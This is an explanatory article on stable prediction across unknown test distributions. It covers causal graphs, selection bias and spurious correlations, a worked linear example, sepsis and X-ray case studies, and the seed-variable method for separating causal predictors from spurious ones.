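# Separating causal from spurious variables for stable prediction under unknown test distributions

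## Prediction when the test distribution is unknown

Stable prediction is the task of training a model on data from one source so that it predicts well, and about equally well, on data from other sources that nobody could inspect during training. Machine learning usually has a weaker goal, which is that a model that does well on held-out data will also do well on new data from the same distribution. Hospitals, schools and regions differ in the people they serve and in how those people's characteristics are correlated, so the distribution may change as soon as someone uses the model in a new place. Some of the correlations the model learned in training can then weaken, vanish or change sign. One response is to first separate the predictors that cause the outcome from those that were only correlated with it in the training data, and keep only the causal ones.

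### One training environment, many unseen ones

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, gave the problem its formal statement. An environment is a joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of the predictors $X$ and the outcome $Y$; in practice it may be one hospital, one region or one period. The analyst receives a dataset from a single environment and must produce a model that predicts across a set $\mathcal{E}$ of unknown environments with a small average error and a small stability error. Writing $D^e$ for the data of environment $e$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ for the number of environments, the two measures are

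$$\text{Average error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \text{Error}(D^e)$$

$$\text{Stability error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\bigl(\text{Error}(D^e)-\text{Average error}\bigr)^2}$$

The average error is the mean of the prediction error across environments, and the stability error is its standard deviation. *Stable Prediction with Leveraging Seed Variable* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures the error within each environment as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual outcomes. A model that is equally inaccurate in every environment has a stability error of zero, so the stability error has to be read alongside the average error. Both measures weight every environment equally, and in an experiment $\mathcal{E}$ can include only the test environments that the researchers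 chose.

The 2022 paper gives two examples of developers who face this problem: medical researchers who train a model and build it into software that many hospitals use, and academics who build a model that governments in different places apply. Confidentiality may keep these developers from ever seeing the users' data.

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it,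 and random guessing gives 0.5. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, later ran the same version in four US health systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

Such a spread does not prove that the model had learned correlations peculiar to its training data, because sepsis is harder for any model to predict in some patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a University of Michigan IHPI summary of research on nine hospitals, reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. But Wong and colleagues also suggest that the first version may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as predictors. An antibiotic order often means that a clinician already suspects infection, and how early the order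 comes depends on local habit, so this kind of predictor could easily be much more informative in one hospital than in another.

### Why adaptation is a different problem

Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model on its own past records before using it. This is a form of domain adaptation, which means training with at least some data from the place where the model will be used. All four health systems in the 2026 study tuned the model this way, and their AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. With one minus the AUROC as the error, the average error is about 0.13 and the stability error is about 0.05. It is unclear how much the tuning contributed to these results, because version 2 is also a different type of model and no site ran it untuned.

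A common form of adaptation weights each training case with predictor values $x$ by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If patients over eighty are twice as common in the new hospital, each of them counts double in training. Kuang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that nobody can compute this ratio without knowing the test distribution, which is unknown by definition in stable prediction. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020) repeats the objection and adds that methods that learn from several training environments cope poorly with shifts that did not occur among those environments.

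Retraining at every new site would avoid the problem. Kuang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is impractical in most real settings, because collecting and labelling new data costs money, fine-tuning takes computing power, and the data are sometimes unavailable. "Most" may be too strong, since four health systems managed to retrain for sepsis. But Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were using the original version of its sepsis model in August 2025, and a hospital with few past cases may have too little data for tuning, which is the kind of situation stable prediction is meant for.

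### What may change and what has to stay fixed

Distributions can shift in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors changes but the distribution of the outcome given the predictors stays the same, as when one hospital has older patients than another. Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less frequent but the distribution of the predictors given the outcome stays the same. For example, an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. When the outcome's mechanism changes, the same causes produce a different distribution of outcomes, as when a new treatment lowers the death rate among equally ill patients.

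A single training set cannot prepare a model for every conceivable change, so something has to stay fixed. In stable prediction that is the mechanism. Divide the predictors into causal variables $C$, which are direct causes of the outcome, and non-causal variables $N$, which are not. (The 2018 paper calls them stable and noisy features.) The invariance assumption is that one probability function $P(y \mid c)$ serves every environment $e$:

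$$P(Y^e = y \mid C^e = c,\, N^e = n) = P(Y^e = y \mid C^e = c) = P(y \mid c)$$

The two claims here are that the non-causal variables add no information about the outcome once the causal variables are known, and that the outcome depends on its causes in the same way everywhere. The non-causal variables may otherwise be causes or effects of the causal variables, or unrelated to them.

A theorem in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020) follows almost directly from the assumption that $P(Y \mid C)$ is the same in every environment. The joint distribution factors into $P(C,N)$ times $P(Y \mid C)$, so environments can differ only in $P(C,N)$, the joint distribution of the predictors. A model that learned $P(Y \mid C)$ exactly would therefore apply in any environment, but in practice analysts seldom know which predictors belong to $C$.

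This literature uses the word "causal" somewhat loosely. A recurring example is recognizing cats in photographs, where ears, noses and whiskers count as causal variables and the grass in the background as a non-causal one. Whiskers do not cause an animal to be a cat, and Kuang and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that "structural relationship with the outcome" would be a better term in some applications.

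### Causal graphs and conditional independence

Causal graphs connect causal structure with patterns in data, which is necessary for separating causal variables from spurious ones. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from $A$ to $B$ means that $A$ directly causes $B$. These graphs are called directed acyclic graphs because following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

The patterns in question are conditional independences. Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given a third, $Z$, if they carry no information about each other once $Z$ is known:

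$$P(A, B \mid Z) = P(A \mid Z)\,P(B \mid Z)$$

Statisticians write this as $A \perp B \mid Z$. With finite data an analyst can only test for it, and such tests make mistakes.

Larger causal graphs are built from three small ones. In a chain, $A \to Z \to B$, $A$ affects $B$ through $Z$. If an infection raises inflammation and inflammation raises temperature, infection and temperature are correlated, but among patients with the same level of inflammation, knowing about the infection does not help to predict temperature. In a fork, $A \leftarrow Z \to B$, $Z$ is a common cause of $A$ and $B$. *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* gives the example of the numbers of storks and births, which can be related through economic development and become independent once the level of development is held fixed. The chain and the fork both imply $A \perp B \mid Z$, so this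 independence cannot distinguish them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes the general problem that observed relationships are typically compatible with more than one causal graph.

A collider, $A \to Z \leftarrow B$, behaves the opposite way. $A$ and $B$ are separate causes of $Z$ and are independent until $Z$ is held fixed. Suppose that two regulators control a gene, that each is independently active half of the time, and that the gene is on whenever at least one of them is active. Across all cells, the four combinations are equally frequent, so $B$ is active half of the time whether or not $A$ is. Selecting only the cells in which the gene is on removes those with both regulators inactive. In the remaining cells, $B$ is always active when $A$ is inactive, but only half of the time when $A$ is active. Selecting on the common effect has made its causes dependent, although neither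 acts on the other. The same happens with quantities if, for example, $Z = A + B$ and $Z$ is known to be 10, because $B$ must then be 3 when $A$ is 7.

An analyst can test for this asymmetry. Any two causal variables affect the same outcome, so they should become dependent when the outcome is held fixed. The seed-variable method of Kuang and his co-authors starts with one known cause, the seed, and uses this dependence to look for the others.

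Larger graphs contain many paths between two variables, and the rule known as d-separation covers them all. A path here is any route along the arrows, in whichever direction they point. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path in either of these cases:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $Z$;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or through others) is in $Z$.

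If $Z$ blocks every path between $A$ and $B$, then $Z$ d-separates them. Holding fixed a descendant of a collider also opens the path (*Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). In the gene example, measuring the protein that the gene produces is enough to link the two regulators, because the protein level is evidence about the gene.

A standard result, which Kuang and colleagues state as a lemma, links the graph to the data. If $Z$ d-separates $A$ and $B$, they are independent given $Z$ in every distribution compatible with the graph. If $Z$ does not d-separate them, they are dependent given $Z$ in at least one such distribution. The second half is much weaker than the first because an open path only makes dependence possible. Concluding that variables connected by an open path are dependent in the data at hand requires a further assumption, faithfulness.

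Faithfulness can fail through exact cancellation. *Inferring cellular networks* has a variant of the gene example in which the gene is on only when exactly one of its two regulators, $A$ and $B$, is active. If each regulator is active half of the time, the gene is on in half of the cells where $A$ is active and in half of the cells where $A$ is inactive, so $A$ on its own looks irrelevant to the gene even though it is one of its causes. If $B$ is instead active 60 per cent of the time, the dependence appears, because the gene is now on in 40 per cent of cells with $A$ active and in 60 per cent of the others. *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* (2014) calls independences that do not depend on such coincidences "robust", and d-separation finds all of them.

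### How selection creates a correlation

Colliders also matter for stable prediction because the process that selects cases for a dataset can itself be a collider. Sample selection bias is the distortion that arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables under study. *Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a training set with many pictures of cats on grass, in which grass becomes a powerful predictor of "cat".

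An invented hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them on a ward that takes part in a research project. Sepsis develops in 10 per cent of patients on that ward and 10 per cent of patients elsewhere. A registry records every patient on the research ward, but only those who develop sepsis on the other wards. It therefore holds 500 records from the research ward, 50 of them with sepsis, and 50 from the other wards, all with sepsis. Although the ward has no bearing on sepsis in the hospital, the sepsis rate in the registry is 10 per cent for the research ward and 100 per cent for the other wards.

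The corresponding graph has arrows from the causal variables to the outcome, an arrow from the outcome to a selection node $S$, and an arrow from a non-causal variable (here, the ward) to the same node:

$$C \to Y \to S \leftarrow N$$

$S$ records whether a case enters the data, and it is a collider. Every case in the data has been selected, so $S$ is always held fixed. This opens the path between $Y$ and $N$ and makes the ward seem to predict sepsis. It also opens the longer path from $C$ to $N$, as long as $Y$ is not also held fixed. In the data, patients from outside the research ward will therefore also have more of the causes of sepsis.

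Under this kind of selection, the invariance assumption $P(y \mid c, n) = P(y \mid c)$ holds for the hospital's patients but not for the registry's records. In the registry, the ward helps to predict sepsis even when every causal variable is known, because all the recorded patients from other wards have sepsis. The assumption is best read as a statement about how outcomes arise in the population, before anyone decides which cases to keep.

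Misleading correlations can also arise without selection. A non-causal variable that shares a cause with the outcome will correlate with it even in a complete sample. A spurious correlation is an association between a non-causal variable and the outcome that can change between environments. If the association does change, the variable is called an unstable variable. The ward is an example. Suppose that a second hospital keeps its registry the other way round, with full records from the ordinary wards and only the sepsis cases from the research ward. The correlation between ward and sepsis would then be reversed, even though sepsis has the same causes in both hospitals.

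## Why models fitted to correlations fail when the distribution shifts

Ordinary training weights each predictor by how much it reduces error on the training data, regardless of why it is associated with the outcome. If that association weakens or reverses in other data, the weight stays the same and the predictions go wrong. A small example with two causes and one non-causal variable shows how large the errors are.

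### A running example

Suppose that an outcome $Y$ has two causes, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and that a third recorded variable, $N$, is an effect of the outcome:

$$Y = C_0 + C_1 + e, \qquad N = sY + h$$

The causes and the noise terms $e$ and $h$ are independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $s$ is how strongly $N$ responds to $Y$. It equals 1 in the training environment and may differ elsewhere. For instance, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness and $N$ the dose of a drug that relieves symptoms without affecting the illness. Then $s$ depends on how clinicians prescribe the drug. It is zero in a hospital where the dose is unrelated to severity, and negative where clinicians avoid giving the drug to the sickest patients.

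In training, $Y$ has variance 3, $N$ has variance 4 and their covariance is 3, so

$$\text{corr}(N,Y) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.87, \qquad \text{corr}(C_0,Y) = \text{corr}(C_1,Y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

A ranking by correlation therefore puts $N$ first. An analyst who kept only $N$ would predict $Y$ as $\tfrac{3}{4}N$, with a mean squared error of 0.75. Predicting $Y$ from both causes gives an error of 1.0, the variance of $e$.

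Using all three variables does better still. Once the causes are known, $N - C_0 - C_1 = e + h$. Half of the variance of this remainder comes from $e$, so the best linear guess at $e$ is half the remainder, and the best linear predictor is

$$\hat{Y} = C_0 + C_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(N - C_0 - C_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(C_0 + C_1 + N)$$

It misses by $(e-h)/2$, which has variance 0.5. On held-out data from the training environment, including $N$ halves the error.

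The example does not satisfy the full invariance assumption, because $N$ reflects $e$ and so adds information about $Y$ even when both causes are known. But $P(Y \mid C)$ is still the same in every environment, which is all a predictor built on the causes requires.

Now take the fitted predictor to an environment with a different $s$. Substituting $N = sY + h$ gives

$$Y - \hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-s)(C_0 + C_1) + (2-s)e - h\bigr]$$

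and, because the four variables are independent with variance 1,

$$\text{Error}(s) = \frac{2(1-s)^2 + (2-s)^2 + 1}{4}$$

| $s$ at test | $C_0$, $C_1$ and $N$ | $N$ alone | $C_0$ and $C_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.0 |
| 1 (training) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.75 | 3.56 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 4.50 | 9.75 | 1.0 |

The larger model has the same error as the model that uses only the causes at $s \approx 0.45$ and $s \approx 2.22$. Including $N$ lowers the error between those values and raises it outside them. At $s = -1$ the larger model's error is 4.5, which is higher than the 3.0 from always guessing the mean. Over three test environments with $s$ equal to 1, 0 and −1, the larger model has an average error of 2.25 and a stability error of 2.05, compared with 1.0 and 0 for the model that uses only the causes.

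Including $N$ also lowers the weights on the causes from 1 to one half. If $N$ is missing at the new site and the software fills in its average, zero, the prediction becomes $(C_0 + C_1)/2$, and its error is 1.5. Bringing the error back to 1.0 requires refitting the model without $N$.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

With few training cases, sampling noise scatters the estimated weights around one half. With more cases, the weights converge to one half, which is right for the training environment but wrong for $s = -1$. In that environment, more data lowers the expected error towards 4.5 but never below it.

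*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states the general point as part of a theorem. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary practice of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, converges on the best predictor for the training environment. That predictor uses whatever spurious correlations the environment contains. The paper only sketches the proof, but this part of the theorem agrees with the algebra above.

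Another part of the theorem is too strong. Fokoué claims that any predictor using spurious features has a higher error in its worst environment than a predictor using only the causes. In the running example, whether this is true depends on how far $s$ can vary. If $s$ always lies between 0.5 and 2, the error of the larger model never exceeds 0.94, and dropping $N$ would be a mistake.

Data from a different environment can help. If an analyst pools equal numbers of cases from $s = 1$ and $s = -1$, the two associations cancel and linear regression gives $N$ a weight of zero. An analyst with only one training environment cannot do this, and a larger sample from that environment would not show that $s$ could change.

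### Where spurious correlations come from

One source is selection, as in the invented sepsis registry. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a training set with many X-rays of older people with pneumonia but few X-rays of younger people. A model trained on this set might learn to predict pneumonia only in older patients. Age does affect the risk of pneumonia, so selection here exaggerates a real relationship.

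Researchers also build such datasets on purpose. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Waterbirds as a standard case. Waterbirds in this dataset mostly appear against water, so a trained model may mistake a landbird in front of water for a waterbird. Selection could also produce the pattern in the running example, if the data collectors mostly kept cases in which $N$ and $Y$ were close.

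A hidden common cause can also create a spurious correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on markers in the images. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. The hospital is the common cause because it determines which marker appears and, through the patients it serves, how common pneumonia is. The learned association does not help predict pneumonia at a new hospital with its own markers.

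In the running example, an unobserved confounder (a hidden common cause) would mean that $N$ shared a component with the noise $e$ instead of responding to $Y$. Kuang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a variable correlated with the outcome's noise is a useful predictor in one environment but may relate differently to the outcome in the next. Their method therefore assumes that there are no unobserved confounders.

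Leaving a cause out of the model can be a problem even when the data include it. LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, omits some causes when there are many of them relative to the number of samples. The weights on the remaining variables then partly reflect the effects of the omitted causes. How much they do so depends on the correlations among the predictors, which can change between environments.

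In the running example, the non-causal variable is an effect of the outcome. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains in X-rays and surgical markings on skin among the cues that diagnostic models have exploited. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung and mark the skin around a lesion they already find suspicious, so both cues result from a diagnosis or a suspicion.

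In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 180,640 patients to train models that predicted death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. But staff finalise these codes only after discharge, and the codes with the largest weights included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because clinicians tend to document minor problems in patients who are otherwise stable.

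Models that predict events within a hospital stay often use codes from that same stay. Ramadan and colleagues found this in 37 of the 92 studies they reviewed, all of which used two versions of the same public database. The evidence is of inflated test scores rather than failures in clinical use. Still, the codes will be unavailable when a clinician needs the prediction, much like $N$ when it is missing from the model above.

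### Failures measured in 2026

Several groups have trained deep learning models to infer a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, as a cheaper alternative to molecular tests. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that these features depend strongly on one another in the training data, so models learn mixtures of them. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples and four cancer types, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

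Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model can predict a BRAF mutation from signs of MSI. Models were substantially less accurate when tested within subgroups, such as tumours that all had MSI, where this cue cannot distinguish tumours with the mutation from those without it. For some tasks the models had scored just over 80 per cent overall, compared with about 75 per cent from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record.

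General-purpose models show a similar weakness when a familiar regularity fails. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 554 generated pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed a familiar subject with its usual number of parts, and the other changed only that number, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. The visible ears determine the right answer, while the kind of animal plays the role of $N$ because it predicts the answer in almost every ordinary picture but misleads in the edited one.

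The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the edited ones. Human accuracy fell from 98.9 to 97.5 per cent, although each human answer was the majority vote of 25 annotators. In 77 per cent of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual count, whereas poor counting would have spread the errors over other numbers as well. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the edited ones, below the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6 per cent.

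Alzahrani and colleagues obtained these results with the models' reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open models raised their average accuracy on the altered images by only 3.8 points, but the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, were not included in that comparison and might gain more. Warning all 16 models that some images were altered raised the average to 53.8 per cent. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported an average counting accuracy of 17.05 per cent on altered logos, animals, game boards and other familiar images. The two studies used different images, so the gap between their results does not measure progress.

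### Detecting reliance on a spurious variable

High accuracy on a random test split is weak evidence of stability. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that the validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. A more informative test is to compute the error separately for cases that follow the suspected correlation and cases that go against it.

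In the training environment of the running example, $N$ differs from $Y$ by $h$, and the larger model's error among cases with a given $h$ is $(1 + h^2)/4$. This is 0.25 where $N$ equals $Y$ and 2.5 where they differ by 3. A model that uses only the causes has an error of 1.0 in both groups. If $h$ is normally distributed, the larger model does worse than the causes-only model in the training cases where $N$ and $Y$ differ by more than 1.73, which are about 8 per cent of the total and can't be seen from its overall error of 0.5.

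Comparing sites also helps, but as with the sepsis model, a gap may only reflect differences between their patients. Even at a new site, an average can hide failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the training sources were generally more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86, which would suggest that spurious correlations did little harm. But on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were more accurate on the training sources were generally less accurate.

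The correlation of −0.60 is not typical of the new data, because it comes from a subset that an optimisation procedure selected to make the correlation as negative as it could. The negative correlation is probably not just a product of the search, because Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models that were not used to choose them, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disease of the lining of the lungs. In a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, by contrast, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 per cent of the test images.

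Subgroup checks require someone to have recorded the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to find the exceptions to a spurious correlation in a trained classifier without those records. The model can fit the cases that follow the correlation with one simple rule, but it has to fit the exceptions more or less individually, so a fixed disturbance of the inputs changes its predictions for the exceptions far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the cases found in this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when using true group labels.

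A more direct check is to change the suspect variable and see whether the predictions change. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to read the hospital or scanner from a model's internal representation does not show that the model uses this information for its predictions. Testing for that use means checking whether performance fails when the cue is absent, reversed or different at a new site.

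In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without images dropped to 20 per cent, so the original options had helped it to guess. In another test, they swapped the images in 40 questions so that a formerly wrong option became correct, and GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the new images may simply have been harder to interpret.

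Yang and colleagues generated images with and without a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0 per cent of questions correctly when the cue was present, compared with 85.5 per cent on ordinary questions from the source benchmarks. The researchers drew the test items from GPT-4o's mistakes and kept only those on which the cue lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The result therefore shows that such cues can mislead a strong model, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

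With tabular data, an analyst can permute the suspect variable, shuffling its values among the cases so that it no longer carries information about any of them. In the running example, permuting $N$ in the training environment raises the larger model's error from 0.5 to 2.5. Reversing the sign of $N$ raises it to 4.5, which is also the model's error in an environment with $s = -1$. Neither change affects a model that uses only the causes.

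Permutation can understate a model's reliance on a variable when another variable duplicates it. If the data held two copies of $N$ that shared its weight equally, permuting one copy would raise the error only to 1.0, so an analyst should permute closely related variables together. Permuting $C_0$ also raises the error to 1.0, even though $C_0$ is a cause. The test measures how much a model relies on a variable, and an analyst needs other grounds to decide whether that variable is causal.

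## How one known cause separates the other variables

Kuang and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 for identifying causal variables when the analyst knows, from outside the data, that one predictor causes the outcome. This predictor is called the seed variable. The analyst tests whether each of the other predictors is independent of the seed given the outcome. Under the method's assumptions, predictors that depend on the seed in this test are causal and the rest are non-causal.

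### The assumptions and the theorem

The method makes three assumptions:

- The invariance assumption holds.
- The causal and non-causal variables are independent, $C \perp N$.
- The analyst knows one causal variable, $C_0$.

The assumption $C \perp N$ applies to the population before selection. Selection may still correlate $C$ with $N$ in the data, which is the situation the method is meant for. Causes may affect one another in any way, and so may non-causal variables.

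Given these assumptions, the theorem states that for every other predictor $X_i$

$$X_i \not\perp C_0 \mid Y \;\Rightarrow\; X_i \text{ is causal}, \qquad X_i \perp C_0 \mid Y \;\Rightarrow\; X_i \text{ is non-causal}$$

Selection distorts how strongly $X_i$ is associated with $Y$, which the seed test does not measure. In their 2022 revision, Kuang and colleagues restricted the theorem's claim about non-causal variables to those with no causal link to the causes.

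### Why a non-causal variable is independent of the seed

The proof goes through the paths in the causal graph. Selection depends on the outcome and on at least one non-causal variable, $N_j$, so the path from the seed to any non-causal variable $N_i$ looks like this:

$$C_0 \to Y \to S \leftarrow N_j \cdots N_i$$

The dots stand for any connection among the non-causal variables, and $N_j$ may be $N_i$ itself. The path is open at the selection node $S$, as in any selected dataset. But $Y$ is the middle variable of the chain $C_0 \to Y \to S$, so holding $Y$ fixed blocks the path.

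A path from the seed could also pass through other causes. Since no causal link joins the causes to the non-causal variables, such a path can leave the group of causes only through $Y$, where it is also blocked. Holding $Y$ fixed opens the connection $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_1$, but that connection ends at another cause. To reach a non-causal variable from $C_1$, the path would have to go through $Y$ again, and a path cannot visit the same variable twice. $Y$ therefore d-separates the seed from every non-causal variable, so the seed is independent of these variables given $Y$ in every distribution compatible with the graph.

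The invented sepsis registry, which leaves out patients without sepsis from the other wards, shows this in numbers. Suppose that the seed is a weakened immune system, and that 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 20 per cent of patients without it have one, whichever ward they are on. The registry then contains these shares of patients with a weakened immune system:

| Patients in the registry | Research ward | Other wards |
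|---|---|---|
| All | 120 of 500 (24%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| With sepsis | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Without sepsis | 90 of 450 (20%) | no records |

The ward and the seed are strongly associated across the whole registry, although they are unrelated in the hospital. The association disappears among patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis all come from the research ward, so the association cannot be tested among them. The seed test correctly classifies the ward as non-causal.

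### Why another cause depends on the seed

The path $C_0 \to Y \leftarrow C_i$ always connects the seed to another cause $C_i$. $Y$ is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path, as it did for the two regulators of the gene. No other variable lies on the path to block it. The two causes may also be connected in other ways, for example because one affects the other, but additional connections cannot close an open path. The outcome therefore does not d-separate the seed from any other cause.

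Kuang and colleagues conclude that the two causes are dependent given $Y$. This step also requires faithfulness, which is not among their three assumptions. If the graph is right, a real dependence on the seed given $Y$ shows that a variable is causal even without faithfulness. But a variable that is independent of the seed given $Y$ could also be a cause whose connections with the seed happen to cancel out.

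### The test in the running example

In the running example, $Y = C_0 + C_1 + e$ and $N = sY + h$, with $s = 1$ in training. With $C_0$ as the seed, the analyst has to classify $C_1$ and $N$ without knowing these equations.

A partial correlation measures the linear association between two variables after removing what a third explains about each of them:

$$\rho_{AB\cdot Z} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AZ}\,\rho_{BZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AZ}^2)(1-\rho_{BZ}^2)}}$$

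If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, note in their survey. The two causes are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$ with $Y$. The seed has a correlation of 0.5 with $N$, and $N$ has one of $\sqrt{3}/2$ with $Y$. This gives

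$$\rho_{C_0C_1\cdot Y} = \frac{0 - \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{2}{3}} = -0.5, \qquad \rho_{C_0N\cdot Y} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\cdot\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}}} = 0$$

| Variable | Correlation with $Y$ | Correlation with $C_0$ | Partial correlation with $C_0$ given $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ (cause) | 0.58 | 0 | −0.5 |
| $N$ (non-causal) | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

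Either ordinary correlation would lead an analyst to prefer $N$ to $C_1$, but holding $Y$ fixed reverses the order. The correlation between $C_0$ and $C_1$ is then negative, because a high value of $C_0$ leaves less of $Y$ for $C_1$ and $e$ to account for. $N$ equals $Y$ plus the independent noise $h$, so it is independent of $C_0$ once $Y$ is known.

Neither partial correlation depends on $s$, so an analyst with training data from $s = -1$, where the correlation between $N$ and $Y$ is just as strong but negative, would classify the variables the same way.

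The example violates the assumption that $C \perp N$, because $N$ is an effect of the outcome and so correlates with the causes even without selection. The test still works because conditioning on $Y$ blocks the chain $C_0 \to Y \to N$. Classifying a non-causal variable depends on the outcome blocking every path from the seed to that variable, and $C \perp N$ is one way to ensure this.

Faithfulness would fail in this example if the two causes had a correlation of about 0.62. This positive association would exactly offset the negative one that comes from holding $Y$ fixed, and the test would miss $C_1$.

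### From the test to a predictive model

The algorithm takes the training data, the seed and a number $k$, which is how many variables to keep. It has four steps:

1. For each predictor $X_i$, test the hypothesis that $X_i \perp C_0 \mid Y$ and record the p-value.
2. Sort the predictors by p-value, from the smallest to the largest.
3. Keep the first $k$.
4. Fit a predictive model of the outcome on these $k$ variables alone.

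The p-value is the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one in the data if the two variables were independent given $Y$. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the variable is causal. Sorting by p-value avoids the need to fix a significance level, but the analyst has to choose $k$ instead.

Fisher's Z test is a common choice for normally distributed data. It converts a sample partial correlation $\hat\rho$ into a statistic that can be compared with the standard normal distribution. With $n$ cases and one conditioning variable, the statistic is $\sqrt{n-4}\,\lvert\operatorname{arctanh}\hat\rho\rvert$. If $C_1$ has a sample partial correlation of −0.5 in 100 training cases from the running example, the statistic is 5.4 and the p-value is below one in ten million. The hypothesis of independence is true for $N$, so its p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere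 between 0 and 1. With $k = 2$, the algorithm would almost certainly keep $C_0$ and $C_1$, and a linear regression on them has an error of about 1.0 in every environment of the running example.

Kuang and colleagues fitted linear models for simplicity, but any kind would work because the selection step does not depend on which model is used. The conditional independence test can also be one that detects non-linear dependence.

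Selection still affects a model fitted to the right variables. In the hospital, 25 per cent of patients with a weakened immune system develop sepsis. In the registry the figure is 40 per cent (60 of 150), because the registry contains every patient with sepsis but only half of those without it. A model trained on the registry with the seed as its only predictor would overestimate the risk. Selection doubles the odds of sepsis for patients with and without a weakened immune system, so the model would still rank patients correctly, but its probabilities would need correcting before anyone used them.

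### Causes that nobody recorded

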